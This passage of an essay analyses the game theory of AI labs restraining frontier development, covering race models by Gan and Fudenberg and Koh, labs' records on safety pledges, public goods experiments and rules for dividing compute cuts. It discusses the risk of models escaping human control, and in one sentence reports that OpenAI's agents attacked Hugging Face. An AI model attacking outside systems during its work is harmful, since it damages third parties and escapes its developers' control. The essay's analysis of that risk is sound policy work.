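Suppose safety improves only if all three labs restrain themselves, and that the improvement is worth 9 to each. This could be true if the main danger is that somebody builds a model beyond human control, since one lab is enough to do that. Economists call this kind of benefit a weakest-link good, because whoever contributes least determines how much everyone gets. If C alone refuses, A and B each give up 4 for nothing, and C gets 0.

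Alternatively, the original benefits could stay the same, with each refusing lab also taking 2 in business from each restrained lab. If C alone refuses, it then gets 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, and A and B get 2 − 2 = 0 each. In the table, the first number in each cell is what a restrained lab gets and the second is what a refusing lab gets.

| Labs that restrain | Original example | Safety needs all three | Refusers also take business |
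|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 / – | 5 / – | 5 / – |
| 2 | 2 / 6 | −4 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| 1 | −1 / 3 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 5 |
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |

When safety needs all three labs to comply, C is not a free-rider, because its refusal leaves no safety for it to benefit from. Under the principle of fair play, A and B have no claim against C, since it got nothing from them. C is also worse off, since it would have had 5 by joining. A self-interested lab would refuse only if it thought safety was worth less than 4, or if it put the chance that both others would comply below 4/9, or about 44 percent.

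C has still wasted 8 of its rivals' money. If C had signed the agreement, its rivals relied on its word and can blame it for the whole loss. If C announced its refusal in advance, they could have saved their 4 each, and can complain only that C denied them the chance of 5. The public has a much stronger complaint, because C's refusal removes all of the protection here, compared with a third in the original example. C may therefore endanger people most in the case where it cannot be a free-rider.

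If safety requires restraint from all three developers, it is also hard for C to demand restraint from A and B in good faith while exempting itself. C would be asking them to make sacrifices for safety that its own conduct makes impossible. If C understands this, it must want something else from their restraint, such as a chance to take their customers.

When refusers take business, C free-rides and also profits at its rivals' expense. A and B end up with 0, the same as if nobody had held back, and C keeps the entire gain from their restraint. C's refusal also raises each one's cost of restraint from 4 to 6, and free-riding that adds to other people's burdens is unfair even by Glover's narrower standard. A and B have less to sell because they are bearing the cost of safety that C enjoys, so C would not answer the charge by saying that winning customers is ordinary competition. C also has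 a stronger temptation to refuse, since it now gains 5 by doing so instead of 1, and a penalty that was large enough before may no longer deter it.

Both changes can apply at once. If safety needs all three and C takes 2 from each rival, C gets 4 by refusing, so it would still rather join and get 5. If C takes 3 from each, it gets 6 and prefers to refuse, although nobody is any safer. A and B could then say that C had made their sacrifice useless and profited from it.

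### Gan's race for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a race in which AI labs compete for customers and share a danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers three equal labs during a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

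The danger of losing control over AI grows with a model's capability, and comes partly from using the model and partly from training a stronger one. A year of safety research cuts that danger, at every later level of capability, to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore helps if the extra research reduces the danger by more than the extra months of exposure add to it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

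The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

Gan works out how much safety another month must bring before a lab will wait for it:

1. Let *V* be the amount by which the total hazard falls if all three labs take a month longer. If one lab takes a month longer by itself, the hazard falls by only *V*/3.
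2. Waiting costs that lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and 2.5 percent because its odds of the prize get worse.
3. The lab therefore waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that *V* must be at least about 8.3 percent.
4. Under a common rule all three labs wait together and nobody's odds change, so the month is worthwhile if *V* is at least 0.25 percent.

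When *N* labs race, each will accept a month's delay only if it adds at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π in safety, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If the labs decide together under a common rule, this threshold falls to *r*. In the three-lab case, the threshold in a race is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

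| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every lab also raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability would be 53.6 percent in a race and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

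A lab that spends 0.06 percent of its computing power on capability has almost stopped capability work. It finishes in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. So the big reduction in risk comes from something close to a long pause. A limit that delayed the industry by a year would leave the probability near one half.

Removing the effect of speed on a lab's chance of winning the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the danger it adds, the same change would close only 39 percent of the gap. The contest and the labs' neglect of danger make each other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to its chance of winning.

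### One lab holding back and one lab refusing

Gan then holds one lab to a slower pace and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's capability share | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case one lab achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the common rule would. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. For the public, though, a fall from 75 to 57 percent would be very large. By Gan's formula, about 14 of those 18 points come from the lab nearly stopping and only 4 from its rivals' response. Critics who say that a developer should stop regardless of what its rivals do could cite this result.

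Gan does not report the opposite case, in which two labs hold back and one refuses, but it can be roughly calculated from the published formulas and figures. The payoffs below are multiples of what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, and the restrained labs all spend 0.06 percent.

| Labs that restrain | Each restrained lab gets | Each refusing lab gets | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
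| 3 | 1.6 | – | 6% |
| 2, and the refuser stays at 50% | 0.54 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 2, and the refuser chooses the share that pays it best | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16–19% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 57% |
| 0 | – | 0.48 | 75% |

The pattern resembles the version of the three-lab example in which refusers take business. A lone refuser does better than it would under the common rule, because it shares in the safety and is almost certain to win the prize. The two labs that hold back do much worse than under the common rule, but slightly better than in an all-out race. So in this model the refuser is a free-rider, and its rivals still have a reason to hold back without it.

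A self-interested refuser would also slow down, to between 3 and 5 percent, because it has nobody left to race when both rivals are years behind, and it would lose everything in a catastrophe. But when only one lab holds back, the other two still race each other.

### Open publication and the White House Accord

Two measures slow the race in Gan's model: a common rule, and a practice in which all labs publish their capability discoveries immediately. If they did, no lab could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so a lab that added to the danger would feel the full effect. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule without anyone ordering them to.

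Real publication would achieve less, because a lab that published six months late would have a six-month head start, and a lab that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. A single lab could therefore spoil this arrangement by free-riding, reading everyone else's findings while withholding its own. Gan's model also leaves out what foreign rivals would do with the findings and how criminals might misuse them.

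In the model, the Accord does not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Its audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. But if every lab raises its safety share to 25 percent, racing labs also raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Making the Accord's terms compulsory would not change this.

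According to Gan, Meta signed the Accord, which does not slow the race, and rejected the kind of agreement that could. The Accord does not slow the other signatories either, so Meta's signature is no weaker evidence of restraint than theirs.

### What Gan assumes

Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgment. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore shows how much the prize must matter to labs if they race this hard, but not whether they do.

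For some inputs, no contest of any strength makes labs settle on 50 percent. The calibration fails if:

- the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed;
- the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent;
- a 12-month pause at the start would still leave it above about 49 percent;
- more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful models, as opposed to training new ones.

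With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent does better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest fixed, labs in short takeoffs race at the maximum.

Meta thinks its rivals exaggerate the danger, so the level of danger matters to its dispute with them. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability to 25 percent, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 percent, but the labs have less to gain from one. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, below the point at which the calibration fails, although the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also assumes that safety researchers learn from extra time, and a developer that doubts the remedy is in effect disputing this assumption. If they learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow the labs, because delay would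 only prolong the exposure.

Gan also counts only the labs' own losses, leaving out those of customers who wait longer for better AI and of people a catastrophe would kill. The 69 months that would suit the three companies may therefore not suit everyone else.

### When only the leader matters

In Gan's model, the risks from each lab add up, so each lab that holds back removes some of the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that the danger depends only on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety knowledge. If two firms start level and one races, the risk is the same as if both did, so the firm that stops gives up its position without reducing the risk.

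One might expect cooperation to be hopeless in this case, but the firm that races would also lose everything in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. The result depends on the danger of racing, which they express as a constant hazard:

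| Hazard of racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms can pace each other indefinitely, each knowing that the other will race if it does. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would get 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is about 1.5 percent, so a modest outside penalty or reward might change its decision.

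In this model, a firm that is behind can race without adding any risk until it catches up with the leader. A distant follower's refusal is therefore harmless at first, but becomes serious when the follower reaches the frontier.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for a time *L* before it releases a model. If it races in secret, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. With *g* at one half, six hidden months give it a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. When the hazard is between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing progress inside the labs. A developer that declines a speed limit but admits such evaluators harms its rivals less than one that declines both, because its rivals can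 see whether they need to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models how trust between rival firms affects whether they stop racing. It opens with a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." In the model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. With more trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

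A developer that refuses joint limits can do harm before it trains anything, by persuading its rivals that it will never stop. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places Zuckerberg closer to Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". But Zuckerberg did delay Muse. A developer that refuses joint limits could reduce that harm by stating what else would make it stop.

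### The number of labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Below a critical market size, each firm can expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), but above that size, firms race even though they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off.

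Gan's results are similar, although each new lab in the model brings its own computing power. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. In the calibrated cases, the risks keep this order even when each extra lab adds its own danger, but individual labs may then slow down as their number grows.

In a market below the critical size, a developer may refuse because it expects to profit, while in a more crowded one it may be in the same trap as its rivals, in which case a binding rule would help it too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and ways of making commitments can each help in some circumstances. A refuser would have good reason to distrust a merger if the companies proposing it expected to be the ones that survived.

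### Meta as the weakest link

When Meta's Muse models reached the frontier in mid-October, Fortune claimed in a headline that they would "kill any hopes" of pacing it. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, uses game theory to argue that "coordinated efforts are doomed to fail if one party doesn't comply", and asks whether the idea was ever realistic. On this reading, Meta is the weakest link. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, similarly singles out Zuckerberg for not joining the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when they called for pacing.

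Game theory does not support a claim that general. In the original three-lab example, A and B get 2 each without C, which is better than nothing. In Gan's model, about half of the common rule's benefit remains even if the refuser continues at full speed. By a rough estimate from the same formula, the risk would fall from 81 to about 37 percent if three of four equal labs held back as far as the common rule requires and the fourth raced at the maximum.

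Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that the danger depends only on the most capable model fits the claim much better. Under that assumption, a company at the frontier that never slows down can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, so Muse's arrival at the frontier would be a turning point. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation fails only if the refuser keeps racing when the danger becomes great enough to threaten its own profits.

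AI probably poses both kinds of danger. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and more caution at OpenAI might have prevented the attack whatever Meta was doing. Each developer can reduce the risk of accidents like this through its own restraint. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be different, because one developer could build it while all the others waited. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and a Chinese developer at the frontier could undo an American limit even if Meta had signed it.

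Meta's rivals can also make their own restraint depend on Meta's through the conditions they set. If developers A and B each promise to slow down only if everyone does, C's refusal releases them both. One of Anthropic's promises to delay has a similar condition, because it depends on every competitor near the frontier containing the risk. Meta's refusal to coordinate does not by itself release Anthropic from that promise, but Meta's failure to contain the risk would if Meta were near the frontier.

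Meta's rivals have acted without waiting for it, which counts against the headline. OpenAI's September pause came less than two weeks after Zuckerberg turned down a joint slowdown, and Anthropic announced its training delay about seven weeks after Muse reached the frontier. Meta's refusal has probably made a joint limit harder to agree on, but there is no such limit yet for it to undermine.

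## Whether pledges are kept and how people respond when they are not

A lab that is willing to hold back if its rivals do the same needs some assurance that they will. Developers have no shared limit on how fast they advance AI, so none has a record of keeping or breaking one. But most frontier developers have made other joint pledges since 2023, and researchers have checked whether they kept them.

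### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more joined in September and Apple the following July, but xAI never did. The commitments did not limit how fast companies could train models. They carried no penalties, and the government created no way to monitor them.

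In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

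The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Meta got 66.7 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3.

Companies tended to do best where compliance required little sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. The commitment on watermarking images and audio had the highest average score, 92.2 percent, partly because companies that make no such models met it automatically. The commitment to protect model weights against theft had the lowest, 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

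A company given a zero may still have kept its word. It may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to publish the details, and most of the commitments did not require it to. The researchers also could not tell what a company would have done without the commitments, so a point does not prove that it gave anything up. But a rival deciding whether to trust a company has much the same public evidence as the researchers had, and that evidence was missing for nearly half of the indicators.

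The scores are more encouraging for an agreement among the leading developers alone. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, came closer to promising restraint. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

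The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that six of the remaining eight had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

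A vague framework does not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But the study also found phrases such as "may consider" applied to decisions as important as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish that a company has broken a commitment.

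The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appeared in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. The institute also recorded who had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Company | Framework promised at Seoul | EU code of practice | Overall safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, mostly implemented | Signed | C+ |
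| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published, implementation in progress | Signed | C |
| Meta | Published, mostly implemented | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not published | No public position | D− |
| xAI | Published, implementation in progress | Signed one chapter | F |
| Mistral | Not published | Signed | F |

Anthropic's rating for implementation rests on what the company told the institute in a survey.

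The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Meta had written in its earlier framework, as METR quotes it, that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development".

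So the leading companies kept their promise to publish but loosened the part that might have burdened them most. They may not have broken the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own thresholds. A company that moves a threshold before reaching it can still comply with the letter of the commitments. But a rival that had held back because it relied on the old threshold would have good reason to feel cheated.

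Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their models' weights. These are fair reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they matter less when the question is whether a company has published a framework or reworded a pledge, because anyone can check that.

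### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Independent experts had completed a voluntary code of practice three weeks earlier to help companies meet those duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents as less work and more legally certain than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

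Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that the code would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its explanation that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

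None of these companies has changed its position since. The list of signatories has become a little shorter, from about 26 companies in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), to 21 full signatories and xAI by September 2026. More importantly, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. For the first year, a company that called the code excessive but promised to obey the law had little to fear if it followed neither the code nor the law.

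Meta has also resisted outside checks at home. In June 2026 it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yet three months later Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House Accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta seems readier to accept commitments that it helps write and that no regulator enforces. The Accord is too recent to show whether Meta will keep its commitments.

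### When signing part of an agreement is unfair

A company that signs one chapter and openly rejects the others deceives nobody. Its rivals know what it has promised and can decide how to respond. This makes xAI's partial signature more honest than a full signature from a company that plans to ignore two of the chapters.

Openness does not settle whether the company is free-riding, however. Suppose the limit in the three-lab example has two parts. Testing costs each lab 1 and benefits every lab by 0.5, while a cap on training costs 3 and benefits every lab by 2.5. Labs A and B accept both parts, and C's choice has these results:

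| What C accepts | C gets | A and B each get |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and the cap | 5 | 5 |
| Testing only | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 6 | 2 |

C helps the others a little by accepting only the testing, but they are still much worse off than if it had accepted the cap. C is still free-riding on the cap, even if it announced its choice in advance. A and B have a weaker complaint if C reasonably believes the cap is useless.

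xAI did nearly the reverse of C, since it accepted the chapter on severe risks and left out those on transparency and copyright. Its rivals' respect for copyright does not make xAI any safer, so it is hardly free-riding on their safety work. It may gain a commercial advantage if it spends less on these duties than they do, but the Act still imposes the duties on it. Authors and publishers would have the clearest complaint if xAI failed to meet them.

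The more serious doubt is whether xAI follows the chapter it signed. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. If that is right, xAI has given rivals a false impression by signing the part it says it supports.

Mistral's record also shows that signing an agreement can be weak evidence of compliance. It signed the whole EU code and the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, and it got the lowest score in the index. Meta refused to sign the code and scored four times as high. A rival predicting how a developer would behave under a speed limit should therefore give more weight to its past conduct than to how many agreements it has joined.

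### Conditional cooperators and free-riders

Economists have studied how people respond to other people's failure to contribute by giving them real money to share or keep. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member of the group. A student who gave *g* when the group gave *G* in total therefore earned

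20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

A student who gave a token lost 0.6 after this return but earned the group 1.6, so the students faced the same kind of trap as the three labs. Each would earn 32 if they all gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything.

The researchers asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. These answers determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so students had a reason to answer truthfully. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 percent matched the others' average until it reached about half of their tokens, then gave less as it rose further.

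Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to. Even a small bias like this can gradually reduce cooperation. If everyone starts by giving 20 tokens and then gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 6.6 tokens five rounds later, even though everyone is trying to roughly match the others. Safety frameworks could decline in the same way. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry because several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models.

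If 30 percent of developers were unconditional free-riders, a group of three would have about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of containing at least one, and a group of five would have an 83 percent chance. These figures are only an illustration, since frontier developers are not a random sample of Swiss students. But they suggest that an agreement that works only if every party is well disposed is likely to fail, even when most of them are.

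### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used the same payoffs but had students play ten rounds with a chance to punish and ten without. In the punishment rounds, students saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce another member's earnings. The first punishment point cost one token and cut the target's earnings from that round by 10 percent, and additional points became more expensive.

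| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 38% | 85% |
| New members every round | 19% | 58% |

Without punishment, contributions declined until most students gave nothing in the last round, but with punishment they held steady or rose. Students punished free-riders even when they would never meet them again and could not gain from it. The fines and the cost of imposing them made groups poorer at first, but higher contributions later made up for the loss.

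The same method works in the three-lab example if C's refusal takes no business from the other labs. C gets 6 by refusing, and one point from each rival would reduce this to 4.8, less than the 5 it would get by joining. The method fails if C takes customers from the labs that hold back. C then gets 10, so A and B need to impose more than five points between them, and they have no earnings to pay for them. When a refuser gains at its rivals' expense, they are less able to punish it, which is a good reason to leave the penalty to a government.

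People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment across Societies*, repeated the experiment in 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, students often punished those who had given more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. In those cities, the chance to punish did little to increase cooperation.

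### Groups facing a shared loss

Public goods experiments of this type reward every contribution. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) made contributions useful only if the total reached a target. Each of six students had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The target was €120, or €20 each if split equally. If the group reached it, everyone kept their remaining money. If the group fell short, everyone risked losing all of it.

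| Chance of losing everything if the group failed | Groups that reached the target | Expected earnings of a student who gave nothing in a failing group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

Half of the groups failed even when failure was almost certain to ruin them and equal contributions would have left each member with €20. At a 10 percent risk, though, the groups were right to keep their money, since keeping it all was worth €36 per member on average. In general, if preventing a disaster requires each party to give up a share *s* of what it has, and the disaster would otherwise destroy everything with probability *p*, prevention is worthwhile only when *s* is less than *p*. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent has a selfish reason to give up 5 percent of its value to prevent the catastrophe, but not to give up half.

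The students knew exactly how much they had to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, examined what happens when people don't know the target. They gave each of ten students 20 chips, ten worth 10 cents and ten worth €1. Every chip contributed paid each member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

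With the threshold fixed at 150, a student in a group that was just reaching it would save 95 cents by withholding a €1 chip and then lose €15. Most groups reached the threshold, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. One more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. The problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, because the giver gets back only 20 cents for a €1 chip, including the usual 5 cents, while the ten students together gain €2.

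The students could make proposals and pledges before contributing. When the threshold was uncertain, they typically proposed a target that would have kept them safe, pledged less than their share of it, and then gave less than they had pledged. The history of the Seoul commitments is somewhat similar, although the companies also had other reasons to weaken their pledges.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it, so frontier developers are in the harder version of the experiment, where the threshold is uncertain. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation returned once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Research that narrows down the danger point could therefore make an agreement easier to keep. A law can also create a definite threshold by attaching a large penalty to training past a stated limit, even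 if the true danger point remains unknown.

### From students to companies

The experiments most closely match the situation of AI developers in their incentives. A company whose rivals hold back is tempted to free-ride, as is a student whose group is generous, and in both cases the free-rider risks being ruined along with everyone else. The leading developers also deal with each other repeatedly and expect to continue, like the groups with constant membership that cooperated most. Their public statements resemble the behavior of the conditional cooperators. By July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had supported a possible pause, but the Future of Life Institute noted that neither had promised to move first.

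The motives carry over less well to companies. Students punished strangers out of anger and with their own money. An executive who gives up revenue to punish a rival has to justify the loss to shareholders, and companies that agree to cut off a refuser may break competition law. Experiments by the psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler also found that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other tend to compete more than individuals do. Shareholders constrain some developers less than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit. These leaders have more freedom to hold back than a typical chief executive, so pressure from investors excuses them less.

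The companies also differ from one another in ways that the students did not. A company with a large lead can survive a delay that would ruin a weaker one. The students could easily recognise an equal contribution as fair, but there is no obvious equivalent for the companies.

The greatest difference is that a computer told the students exactly what everyone had given, whereas developers have to rely on published documents, leaks and outside evaluators. Rivals may not trust the evaluators. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics object to METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Musk has proposed that companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have no wish to flatter the developer, though they might exaggerate its faults.

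Even accurate reports would achieve little if no one acted on them. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. She would also require companies to fix the faults that testers find. In the experiments with repeated rounds, cooperation declined when students could not punish free-riders, even though they could see every free-rider's contribution.

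## Dividing the burden, and who makes up the shortfall

AI developers have very different amounts of computing power and money, and they disagree about which of them creates the most danger. A developer that refuses a limit can therefore say that it is willing to hold back, but that its rivals are asking it to do more than its fair share. Its fair share is the part of the burden it would bear if every developer did what it should.

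Suppose labs A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of research compute (computing power used to make their models more capable), and the total has to fall by 30. Someone would first have to decide what counts as research compute. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much than too little, so that labs gain less by relabelling their work. Once the labs agree on what to count, they could divide the cut in at least six plausible ways.

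### Six rules for the same cut

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | A's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 40 | 20 | 10 | 57% |
| Proportional cuts | 35 | 21 | 14 | 50% |
| Equal cost | 38 | 18 | 14 | 54% |
| Ability to bear | 45 | 25 | 0 | 64% |
| Contribution to the risk | 30 | 23 | 17 | 43% |
| One ceiling for all | 25 | 25 | 20 | 36% |

Equal cuts, which take 10 units from each lab, favour the leader. C loses half of its research compute and A only a fifth, so A goes from having 2.5 times as much as C to 4 times as much.

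Proportional cuts take the same share from every developer, such as 30 percent. They also suit the leader, though less obviously, because rivals can't use the slowdown to catch up. Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage fits such a rule. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is "currently winning that AI race", and the leading company has the most to gain from keeping the current ranking.

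A proportional rule also rewards whoever buys the most chips before the baseline date. If A adds 10 units just before that date, the total is 110 and has to fall to 70. A then keeps about 38 units instead of 35, while B and C drop to about 19 and 13. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 mostly avoided this problem by measuring cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 emissions, which governments could no longer change.

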